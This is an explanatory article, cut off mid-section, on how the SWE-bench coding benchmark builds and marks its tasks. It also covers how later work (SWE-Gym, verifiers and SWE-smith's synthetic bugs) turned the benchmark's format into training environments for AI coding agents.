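# How SWE-bench, a test of AI coding agents, became infrastructure for training them

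## What SWE-bench asks of a model and how it marks the answer

SWE-bench is a standard set of test problems, or benchmark, for AI systems that write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source project, and a program marks the answer by running the project's own tests. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023, when the best language model they tried solved about 2% of the problems. It became the usual measure of AI coding ability. From late 2024, researchers and companies also copied its format to make training material for such systems.

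### Issues, pull requests and unit tests

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files and the history of every change to them. Many open-source projects host their repositories on GitHub, a website where anyone can read the code and suggest changes. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an issue, a written description of the problem. Someone with a solution then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers review the change and may merge it into the project.

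Careful developers also include unit tests in a pull request. These short programs call one piece of the code with known inputs and check the result. Large projects accumulate thousands of them and run them after each change to catch fixes that break something elsewhere.

Many merged pull requests therefore come with a description of a problem, a solution the maintainers accepted, and an automatic check of that solution. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pull requests into test problems. The standard coding test at the time, HumanEval, had 164 handwritten problems, most of them solvable in a few lines of code.

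### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if its text linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and if it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates. A script then split each change by file path. Edits to test files became the test patch, and everything else became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution.

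The researchers next filtered the candidates by running the code. For each one, they installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the test patch and ran the affected test files. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same files again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they show whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests and show whether the rest still works.

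The researchers removed a candidate task if the installation failed or if it had no fail-to-pass test. They also removed tasks whose first run stopped on a missing name. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that only the gold patch creates, under a name no solver could be expected to guess. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It does not get the tests or the gold patch, and the issue text excludes comments posted after work on the pull request began, since these might give away the solution. The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside a single function, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to edit.

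### The marking rule

To mark an answer, the harness (the software that runs and scores the benchmark) takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the test patch, applies the model's change and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved and scores 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. Otherwise it scores 0. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A change that fixes the reported bug but breaks one older feature scores 0, the same as an empty answer. A patch that the harness cannot apply, even after automatically trying to repair its formatting, also scores 0. A test missing from the output counts as failed. Tests that failed both before and after the human fix are ignored, as are tests that the human fix broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

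The harness never compares the model's code with the gold patch, so a model can solve the problem in its own way. This is a strength of the design, but it also makes the score only as reliable as the tests, and later audits found many tests that reject correct answers.

In the first experiments, a keyword search picked some files and the model wrote its patch in one go, without being able to explore the code. Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the gold patch edits, it resolved only 4.8%. Most later systems are agents, in which a language model works in a loop. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a script, reads the output, and chooses the next command, until it submits a change.

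### One task from start to finish

The task django__django-11099 is named after its repository and pull request number. Django has two validators that check whether a username is acceptable, one for names in plain English characters (ASCII) and one for names in any script (Unicode). Robert Grosse reported on the project's issue tracker that both validators accept names that end with a line break (*UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*).

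The cause is one symbol in a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted text. The old pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the text, the square brackets list the permitted characters, `+` requires one or more of them, and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the pattern accepts a name followed by a line break. The symbol `\Z` matches only at the very end. Grosse proposed replacing both markers, which gives `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

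The developer who took on the issue checked the start of the pattern as well, found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this code, and left `^` alone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the resulting gold patch. It changes two lines in one file, one line per validator:

- before: `^[\w.@+-]+$`
- after: `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`

Debian, a Linux distribution that packages Django, has copies of the tests from before and after the fix in its archive. In *test_validators.py* from Django 1.11, which predates the fix, each of the two validators has a test with a list of names it must reject, and none of those names contains a line break. The copy from Django 4.2 adds an entry to both lists, the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. With this entry, the two tests fail on the old code, because the validators accept it, and pass once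 the gold patch is applied, which makes them fail-to-pass tests. The same file also tests Django's password rules, for example by checking that the password "godzilla" is rejected as too common. The fix does not touch that code, so these tests pass before and after it, and they guard against side effects.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) includes two recorded attempts. The first agent looked for the file in a folder that did not exist, then found it and edited both patterns. It wrote two scripts to reproduce the bug, but both crashed because Django's settings were missing. A third script tested only the patterns. The agent submitted its answer without running Django's own tests or deleting the three scripts. The record of this attempt is 98,806 characters long, though the fix changed only two lines. The second agent compared the old and new patterns on sample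 names, edited both validators and ran Django's 494 tests for user accounts, which all passed.

Both agents followed the reporter's suggestion and wrote `\A` where the gold patch has `^`, but their code behaves the same way and passes the same tests. An agent that corrected only the ASCII validator would pass only one of the two username tests, so the task would count as unresolved.

### Lite, Verified, Multilingual and Pro

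Running an agent on 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the SWE-bench team also offers Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. According to SWE-bench's website, these come from 11 of the 12 repositories and tend to be self-contained bug fixes. In each one, the gold patch edits a single file, the issue has at least 40 words and no images or outside links, and no test checks the wording of an error message.

Verified has 500 tasks and became the version whose scores AI companies usually quoted. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company made it with members of the SWE-bench team. OpenAI was using the original benchmark to track how far its models could act on their own, and had found tasks that no solver could reasonably pass. In one, from scikit-learn, a hidden test required the exact text of a warning that the maintainers had settled on only while discussing the pull request.

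OpenAI recruited 93 developers with experience in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately graded each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including those with other serious problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then kept as many as it could of the remaining tasks that would take a developer over an hour, and chose the rest of the 500 at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long, and 196 should take less than 15 minutes.

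GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, resolved 33.2% of the tasks in Verified with the best agent software tested, compared with 16% in the original set. Part of the increase came from Verified's easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This supports OpenAI's view that the original set understated what models could do. By February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it because of leaked answers and remaining faults in the tests.

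SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format beyond Python. Kabir Khandpur built it with the SWE-bench team from 42 repositories in 9 programming languages, and checked its 300 tasks by hand. It uses the same collection method and marking rule as the original.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different group, at the data company Scale AI. It contains 1,865 longer tasks in several languages, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and the group holds back 858 to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones. Besides the issue, each task includes a list of requirements written by people and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions to create. The answer must again pass fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

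### The training data of 2023

The original release already included training data. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 19,000 more issues, each paired with its pull request, from 37 other Python repositories, so that no project appeared in both the training data and the benchmark. They did not require these pull requests to include tests, which allowed the training set to be much larger than the benchmark.

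They used it for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce the answers in the examples. They started with CodeLlama, an openly available model for code, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Each example showed the model an issue and the files that needed editing, and the answer to imitate was the gold patch. About 10,000 examples remained after they removed the very long ones.

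The resulting models, SWE-Llama 7b and 13b, each resolved 0.70% of the benchmark when a keyword search chose the files. SWE-Llama 13b reached 3.97% when it was given exactly the right files, not far behind Claude 2. Every file in the training examples had needed a change, and Jimenez and colleagues suspected that this explained the gap, because the models had learned to edit whatever they were shown.

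Copying finished patches also teaches a model nothing about the work that leads to them. An agent's trajectory is the full record of that work on one task, like the 98,806 characters of the Django attempt. Fine-tuning can use trajectories as examples too, if good ones are available. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of the right answer. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The SWE-bench marking rule, which gives 1 for a resolved task and 0 for any other, can serve as the reward unchanged.

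But a reward of this kind requires working code and tests to run on it, and the 2023 training data came with neither a prepared environment nor a way to score an attempt. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that this data was useful only for imitation. The 2,294 benchmark tasks did have working environments and tests, but a model trained on them could no longer be fairly tested on them. Pan and colleagues therefore built a collection of similar tasks from other repositories, which they named SWE-Gym.

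## SWE-Gym: the benchmark's own procedure applied to other repositories

Pan and colleagues, from three American universities and Apple, released SWE-Gym in December 2024. It contains 2,438 tasks in the SWE-bench format, all from repositories that SWE-bench does not use. Each task comes with an environment, a snapshot of the repository with its dependencies (the other software it needs) installed, so an agent can work in it and run tests. The researchers used the tasks to train models that fix issues and models, called verifiers, that estimate whether an attempted fix succeeded.

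### Why a marked task is nearly a training environment

Reinforcement learning describes every problem as an agent that acts on something with a state, observes what happens, and at some point receives a reward. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) matches these terms to the parts of a software task. The table applies that scheme to the Django username task.

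| Term | In a SWE-bench task | In the Django example |
|---|---|---|
| State | All files and running programs in the environment | Django before the fix, plus whatever the agent has changed |
| Action | A command | Opening the validators file, or editing a pattern |
| Observation | The issue text at the start, then the output of each command | Grosse's report, then file contents and test results |
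| Reward | 1 if the submitted change passes all the required tests, otherwise 0 | 1 if the two username tests and all the pass-to-pass tests pass |

The agent never sees the whole state, so it chooses each action from its history so far, h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a an action. A model with weights θ gives every possible next action a probability, π_θ(a_t | h_t), and this rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Every step before the last earns a reward of zero, so the total reward for a trajectory is the test result. Training searches for weights that maximize the expected reward.

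A training environment therefore differs from a benchmark mainly in how the score is used. A benchmark's harness only reports the score, while a training program uses it to adjust the model's weights, then resets the environment and has the model try again. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which presents a system for running this kind of training, describes SWE-bench's own data as a task description plus a "Gym Environment". The term comes from Gym, a library of practice problems for reinforcement learning that OpenAI released in 2016.

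In these terms, the 19,000 training examples released with SWE-bench supplied only the first observation (the issue) and one finished answer. Other collections had different gaps. HumanEval and the 10,000 programming exercises in APPS came with tests that a computer could run, but their problems did not involve a large codebase. R2E used whole repositories with working environments, but it had only 246 tasks, and its instructions were artificial.

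### Building the 2,438 tasks

Pan and colleagues used a GitHub search tool to find Python repositories created before July 2022 with at least 300 lines of code, more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), more than 500 pull requests and more than 100 contributors. They ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on the 358 repositories they found. This produced 64,689 tasks, though the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 66,894. They published this larger set as SWE-Gym Raw. Like the training data of 2023, it came without the projects installed or the tests checked.

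Installing the projects took the most work. No single installation method works for every Python project, and old code often needs old versions of its dependencies. The researchers therefore chose just 11 repositories that had yielded many tasks, including the data-analysis library pandas. They grouped the tasks by project version to reuse much of the setup. For each task, they worked out the dependencies from the project's configuration files, automatic test scripts and documentation as they stood when the user filed the issue.

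The researchers then ran SWE-bench's validation script and kept a task only if the gold patch made more tests pass. Producing the 2,438 remaining tasks took about 200 hours of human work, or roughly five minutes each. It also took 10,000 CPU core hours, equivalent to running one processor core for a little over a year. Pan and colleagues saved each environment as a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start an identical copy of the installed project. The images average 2.6 GB and take up 6 TB in total.

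Many of the tasks come from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test programs without using the real ones. *SkyRL v0 80 data*, a later training set that reuses SWE-Gym tasks, includes a typical example, which differs from a SWE-bench task only in its repository. A user reports that moto's imitation of a password store fails to delete an entry by its full Amazon resource name unless the user also forces immediate deletion. The fail-to-pass test is named `test_delete_secret_by_arn`. The pass-to-pass tests check other operations of the password store, such as reading an entry that has no value.

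On average, though, SWE-Gym's tasks are larger, with gold patches that change 70 lines in 2.5 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. Models also scored lower on SWE-Gym. Pan and colleagues suggested that the repositories may be harder, since nearly a third of the tasks come from pandas, or that models and agent software may have become too closely fitted to SWE-bench.

Pan and colleagues chose to set up the environments by hand. At about the same time, a group at the cloud company Nebius tried one general installation script on every task and discarded those on which it failed, leaving 6,415 tasks, more than twice SWE-Gym's 2,438. Pan and colleagues objected that such a procedure favours projects with simple dependencies. Manual setup avoids that bias within SWE-Gym's 11 repositories, but these are a narrow sample of the world's software, and 200 hours of work for every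 2,438 tasks does not scale well. The method also needs issues and tests that people have already written, which *R2E-Gym* (2025) lists as a limitation. SWE-smith later avoided the need for human-written issues by inserting bugs into working code, though it still relied on each project's existing tests.

### Imitating successful attempts

The main experiment used a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. A model attempts many tasks, the tests score the attempts, and the researchers discard every trajectory that failed. They then train a model to imitate the remaining ones. In the notation above, training lowers the quantity

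L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

where the sum runs over all the actions in all the successful trajectories. Lowering L makes each of these actions more probable in the situation in which it occurred. The tests only decide which trajectories enter the sum. The model that makes the attempts, often called the teacher, can be a stronger one than the model that learns from them.

Pan and colleagues used two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent program that gives a model a command line and a file editor. On SWE-Gym Lite, a selection of 230 easier tasks, Claude solved 67 and GPT-4o solved 19 under the same settings. The researchers ran GPT-4o far more often, at various levels of randomness and also on the full collection. They collected 491 successful trajectories, 424 of them from GPT-4o, and 5,557 failed ones. A successful trajectory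 averaged about 19 turns and 18,578 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Filtering by success also skews the training examples toward tasks the teacher models could solve more easily. The 491 trajectories cover only 294 different tasks. Moto supplied 155 of the trajectories and pandas only 70, although pandas accounts for nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks.

The trained models were the 7, 14 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5-Coder, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives their resolve rates before and after training, with one attempt per task.

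| Model size | Lite, before | Lite, after | Verified, before | Verified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| 14 billion | 2.7% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| 32 billion | 3.0% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.6% |

These are large gains from a few hundred examples. SWE-Llama, which was trained on about 10,000 gold patches, resolved less than 1.5% of Verified. The two models aren't directly comparable, because Qwen was newer and better and could explore the code, while SWE-Llama had to write its patch in one go. But Qwen did poorly with the same agent software before it was trained on the trajectories, so the training clearly helped.

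Training partly taught the models how to operate as agents. Before training, the smallest model got stuck on 40% of the tasks in Verified, repeating exactly the same action for three turns. Training reduced this to 21%. The share of tasks on which the medium model left the code unchanged fell from 45% to 14.5%. Such failures have little to do with understanding the bug. The largest model fits this explanation less well. After training, it left the code unchanged slightly more often, on 13.8% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but resolved almost three times as many.

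A second agent program, MoatlessTools, leads the model through a fixed workflow and leaves it fewer decisions. In MoatlessTools, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model resolved 19.0% of Lite, more than the trained version did in OpenHands. Better-designed agent software could therefore provide some of the benefit of training.

Pan and colleagues' comparison with Lingma SWE-GPT suggests that imitation doesn't require an environment with working tests. Lingma's developers had no tests to run, so they kept trajectories whose edits resembled the human fix. Their model with 7 billion weights resolved 18.2% of Verified, compared with 10.6% for SWE-Gym's model of the same size, though Lingma's model had learned from 90,000 pull requests and used a more specialised workflow. For imitation, test results are one of several ways to choose good examples. They are much harder to replace when a model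 has to learn from its own attempts, which may look nothing like the human fix.

Pan and colleagues also trained on a quarter and on half of their 491 trajectories, and found that scores kept rising with the amount of data. They had stopped at 491 because of their budget, and concluded that computing power, rather than the number of tasks, was limiting their results.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

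Pan and colleagues used both agent programs to test whether a model could improve by practising on SWE-Gym, without a stronger teacher.

Training the model on its own successful trajectories failed in OpenHands. Pan and colleagues ran the trained 32-billion-parameter model over SWE-Gym six times and collected 868 successful trajectories. They added these to the 491 from GPT-4o and Claude and trained the original Qwen model on the mixture. It resolved 26 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (8.7%), compared with 46 (15.3%) when trained on the GPT-4o and Claude trajectories alone. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggested that a stronger starting model might help, or a more advanced method such as proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

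MoatlessTools gave better results, at least for the small model. Pan and colleagues started with Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned and used no teacher model. They had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt the 230 tasks of SWE-Gym Lite 30 times, trained it on its successful attempts, and repeated the process once. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite rose from 7.0% to 9.0% after the first round and to 10.0% after the second. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% after the first round, a gain of two tasks out of 300, and did not improve after the second.

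When a model attempts the same tasks repeatedly, it solves the easy ones many times and the hard ones rarely, so training on every success would mostly teach it what it can already do. The researchers therefore kept at most two successful trajectories per task, preferring those with fewer steps. The small model trained on the resulting 62 trajectories resolved 9.7% of Lite, about the same as the 9.3% it reached with all 172. Limits of one and three gave 9.0% and 7.7%. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, too few to show that two is the best limit, but the smaller set made training faster with no visible loss in performance.

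Golubev and colleagues later got a much larger gain by training a model on its own successes. They used Qwen2.5-72B, a general model with 72 billion weights, which often wrote commands in the wrong format. It attempted 7,249 tasks from a larger collection ten times each and produced 6,548 successful trajectories. The researchers trained it on these but left out the steps that had caused formatting errors, so that it would not learn to repeat them. Its resolve rate on Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. The method can therefore work, despite its failure in OpenHands, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which change mattered.

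Golubev and colleagues used this only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning proper, in which it keeps making new attempts and also learns from those that score below average. SWE-Gym's tasks could support that too. In May 2025, Cao, Hegde and colleagues reported in *SkyRL-v0* that a first run with about 300 training tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.0% to 14.6%. The original SWE-Gym experiments did not include this kind of training. Their best trained agent learned by copying attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, which had been filtered by test results.

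### Verifiers and the choice among several attempts

An agent that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fifth, but the extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one. Using the hidden tests to choose would be cheating on a benchmark, and in ordinary work nobody has yet written tests for an unfixed bug. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a trajectory and estimates the probability that it solved the task.

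SWE-Gym made the training data easy to produce, since its tests had already labelled every trajectory as a success or a failure. The researchers took 1,318 successful trajectories, 443 from GPT-4o and Claude and 875 from their own trained agent, and added an equal number of failures. They trained another copy of the 32-billion Qwen model to read each trajectory and answer YES or NO to the question of whether the agent had resolved the request. When the verifier is in use, its score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

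score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the verifier gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The agent attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the system submits the highest-scoring attempt.

The trained OpenHands agent resolved 20.6% of Verified with one attempt per task. When the trained verifier chose among 8 attempts, the score rose to 29.8%, and with 16 attempts it rose to 32.0%. A perfect verifier would have scored 42.8% with 16 attempts, because at least one attempt was correct on that share of the tasks. The trained verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

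For the result on Lite, Pan and colleagues used a different system, the 32-billion-parameter agent in MoatlessTools with its own verifier. Choosing among eight attempts raised its resolve rate from 19.7% to 26.3% (26.0% in the paper's summary). Both results were records for systems with openly available weights, but they did not last long. Wang (2025) reported in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* that by April 2025, OpenHands resolved 60.6% of Verified with a single attempt. Xingyao Wang, one of the two lead authors of SWE-Gym, had trained a new verifier, and using it to choose among five attempts raised the score to 66.4%.

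The new verifier also scored the individual steps of an attempt. If the finished change passed the tests, the last step received 1 and each earlier step received 0.99 times the value of the step after it, so a step ten places before the end received about 0.90. Every step of a failed attempt received 0. Wang hoped such scores could eventually guide an agent while it was working.

How well a verifier chooses among an agent's attempts depends heavily on which models' attempts it was trained on. When Pan and colleagues trained one only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, their own agent's resolve rate soon levelled off at around 22% as the verifier was given more attempts to choose from. With a verifier trained in the same way on a mixture that included the agent's own attempts, the rate reached about 27% with eight attempts to choose from.

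About fifteen months after SWE-Gym's release, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a more severe form of the same weakness in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained small verifiers on SWE-Gym trajectories alone and used them to choose among attempts by two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test covered the 148 tasks in Verified on which some of the eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The verifier picked a correct attempt 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. It did slightly better than chance among Sonnet's attempts and clearly worse among Opus's. Its choices may have depended more on the habits of particular models than on whether their work was correct.

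Wang and colleagues also tested these verifiers on sessions in which people had used OpenHands for their own projects. They judged success by whether the maintainers merged the pull request, or by how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. They then measured the chance that a verifier scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The verifiers trained on SWE-Gym scored 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival. One trained on real sessions scored 0.69 for survival, and it also picked a correct attempt on 73.8% of the 148 benchmark tasks. Its training also included 24 labels for visible behaviour, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, so the real sessions may not account for all of the improvement. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the poor transfer from benchmark to practice to the nature of everyday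 development, where goals change during a session and success often depends on whether the work survives review, which a fixed set of tests does not measure.

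## SWE-smith and other generators of synthetic tasks

SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of human work, largely because each one needed an old version of a project with equally old dependencies. SWE-smith, released in April 2025, generates training tasks from only one working version of each project. Its developers install that version once and break it in many ways, and each broken copy becomes a task. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reported 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, about twenty times as many as SWE-Gym.

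### Why the benchmark's maintainers built a generator

Four of the seven people who wrote the SWE-bench paper (John Yang, Carlos Jimenez, Alexander Wettig and Ofir Press) also worked on SWE-smith, as did Kabir Khandpur, who built SWE-bench Multilingual. Yang had maintained the SWE-bench leaderboard for over a year and had seen Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet pass 50% on Verified. In *Introducing SWE-smith*, Yang (2025) wrote that "for open source to play catch-up", researchers needed data and environments. SWE-bench users were also asking the team more and more often how to repeat its procedure on other repositories.

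The team knew that procedure was slow. Collecting the pull requests for SWE-bench had taken one week, and building the environments had taken ten. Reworking the environments for Verified took another eight weeks. Yang said that installing one old version of one project could easily take 45 minutes, and that some of the old dependencies had disappeared.

With SWE-smith, the people who ran the SWE-bench leaderboard also supplied material for training agents to score higher on it. They released the generator, the tasks and the trained model for anyone to use. The tasks keep the SWE-bench format, so existing SWE-bench agents can run on them.

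### One environment, many tasks

SWE-bench starts with a pull request and tries to rebuild the project as it stood at the time. Yang noticed that this is often unnecessary, since code written in 2021 is usually still there in 2025. One can undo a fix in a recent version of the project instead of going back to the version before it. The same environment then works for every task in that repository, including tasks with bugs that nobody reported.

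An AI agent does much of the installation. Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fresh copy of each repository and asked it to install the project and get the existing tests to pass. The model ran in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program from the same group. An average run took 17 steps and cost $0.72. A researcher then read the record of the run and picked out the commands that worked, which took 3 to 20 minutes per repository. The researcher finished 125 repositories in about 18 hours and gave up on 17 others.

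All the environments together take up 295 GB, or about 6 MB per task, compared with 2.6 GB for SWE-Gym.

SWE-smith took much less labour than SWE-bench to make tasks from Flask, a small web framework that is one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. SWE-bench has 11 tasks from Flask, and the team estimated that making them took 38 hours. For SWE-smith, the researchers spent 10 minutes working out how to install a recent version. A model then wrote 402 candidate bugs in 23 minutes, for $2.47 in fees, and running the tests to find the 267 usable ones took 14 minutes.

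The 267 tasks also cover far more of the project. Together they break 422 of Flask's 474 tests, or 89%, while the fail-to-pass tests in the 11 SWE-bench tasks make up 7% of the tests those tasks run. Developers add most tests together with code that already works, so few real bug fixes make those tests go from failing to passing, but artificial bugs can break them.

### How SWE-smith breaks a program

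Yang and colleagues used five strategies. In one, LM Modify, they gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a working function and told it to rewrite the function with a bug. They asked for a subtle logic error that would make existing tests fail but still let the program start. Each request included three suggestions drawn at random from a list, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, or changing `(a + b) * c` to `a + (b * c)`. They also told the model not to write comments about the bug, because it otherwise tended to mark the bug's location.

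In LM Rewrite, the researchers delete the body of a function, show the model the rest of the file, and ask it to write the function again. The model sees the function's name, its inputs and any description in the code, but not the original version. If the new version breaks a test, the researchers use it as the bug. Because the model isn't asked to introduce a bug, its errors are unintentional and may be closer to what a programmer would get wrong.

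The third strategy uses no model and incurs no fees. A program converts a function or class into a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the code's parts and how they fit together. It then makes a random change to the tree and converts it back into code. There are 13 kinds of change, including removing a loop, changing a number by one and swapping the two branches of a condition. For example, a function might return a saved page if one exists and otherwise build a new one. After the swap, it would try to return a saved page only when none exists.

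Some of these edits work much better than others. Swapping the branches of a condition broke at least one test in 49% of cases, while shuffling the order of the functions inside a class did so in only 2%. The low figure is expected, since that order rarely matters in Python. The program also skips very simple functions, where a bug would be uninteresting.

Yang and colleagues call the fourth strategy PR Mirror. It takes a real pull request, usually from 2023 or later, and undoes it in the current version of the project. Standard tools for reversing a change mostly failed because later edits had moved the surrounding lines, so the researchers gave a model the old change and the current file and asked it to write the file without the change. They skipped pull requests that edit more than eight files, on the grounds that no system had solved a SWE-bench task whose fix edits more than six.

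SWE-smith tested PR Mirror on 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django and recovered 92 of them. In 84 cases, exactly the same tests failed as in the original task. PR Mirror can also use pull requests that SWE-bench has to reject. It doesn't require a linked issue, and only about 30% of the mirrored pull requests had one. It doesn't require new tests either, as long as undoing the pull request makes some existing test fail.

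The last strategy combines bugs that have already passed the filter, either two to four from the same file or two to five from the same part of the project. This creates a harder task, with more places to repair.

### The filter and the issue text

For each candidate, the harness applies the bug and runs the project's tests. The candidate becomes a task if at least one test that used to pass now fails. The tests that newly fail become the fail-to-pass tests, and those that still pass become the pass-to-pass tests. The reference solution is to remove the bug. The table gives the yield, the share of candidates that became tasks. Its last column shows how many successful trajectories from each kind of task Yang and colleagues later used to train their main model.

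| Strategy | Candidates | Tasks | Yield | Trajectories used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 11 |
| LM Rewrite | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 1,532 |
| Syntax-tree edits | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 1,495 |
| PR Mirror | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 1,848 |
| Combined bugs | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 130 |
| All | 100,074 | 50,137 | 50.1% | 5,016 |

A model also writes each task's problem description. It receives the bug, the source code of one failing test and the output of all the failing tests. It also receives a randomly chosen issue from SWE-bench Verified as a style sample, so the training tasks copy the benchmark's writing style as well as its format. The model is instructed to imitate the sample closely, including poor formatting and chatty asides, and to explain how to reproduce the problem without revealing the cause or naming a test.

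In SWE-smith, the fail-to-pass tests are ordinary tests that remain in the repository while the agent works, whereas SWE-bench adds them only after the agent has finished. A SWE-smith agent can therefore run the project's tests, see which ones fail and start from there. Yang and colleagues accepted this for training but advised against using the tasks for evaluation. They suggested that deleting the failing tests beforehand, and checking the issue texts for vagueness or leaked solutions, would be a start towards making the tasks suitable for that purpose.

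### What a task costs

Yang and colleagues put the total cost of the collection at about $1,360. That cannot include an issue text for every task, because 50,137 texts at 2.54 cents each would cost $1,273 and the candidates for LM Rewrite alone cost about $468, which together exceed the total.

The price of a single task is also easy to underestimate. An LM Rewrite candidate costs 3.93 cents, but only 35% of the candidates break a test, so it takes nearly three attempts to get one valid bug:

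- one valid bug: 3.93 / 0.35 ≈ 11.2 cents
- one issue text: 2.54 cents
- 1,000 complete tasks: 1,000 × 13.8 cents ≈ $138

The paper gives a cost of $65 for the same 1,000 tasks. That figure is 1,000 times the sum of 3.93 and 2.54 cents, and it doesn't account for yield. Even with yield included, a task costs about 14 cents in model fees, while each SWE-Gym task took about five minutes of a researcher's time.

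### Training on the tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the collection with rejection sampling fine-tuning, the same method SWE-Gym used. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in SWE-agent. They selected 5,016 of its successful trajectories, from 123 repositories and with at most three per task. They then used these to train the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5-Coder, which SWE-Gym had also used.

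The resulting model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, resolved 40.2% of Verified with one attempt per task. This was the best result at the time for a system with openly available weights, and nearly double the 20.6% that SWE-Gym's model resolved. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks, though, because the new model was trained on ten times as many trajectories, and these came from a stronger model than GPT-4o, which had generated most of SWE-Gym's.

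SWE-agent-LM-32B failed in much the same ways as the models trained on SWE-Gym. In more than a quarter of its attempts, it issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to page through a file instead of searching it. Claude 3.7 did this in fewer than 4% of its attempts. When SWE-agent-LM-32B got into such a loop, it failed 89% of the time. In about half of its failures, it hit the limit on steps or cost before submitting an answer.

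### Which tasks make good training material

Yang and colleagues ran several smaller experiments to find out what makes a task useful. They first compared four of the strategies, leaving out combined bugs. Claude 3.7 attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind and solved 745 of the syntax-tree edits, 605 of the LM Modify tasks, 557 of the PR Mirror tasks and 507 of the LM Rewrite tasks. The researchers then trained one model per strategy, each on 507 successful trajectories.

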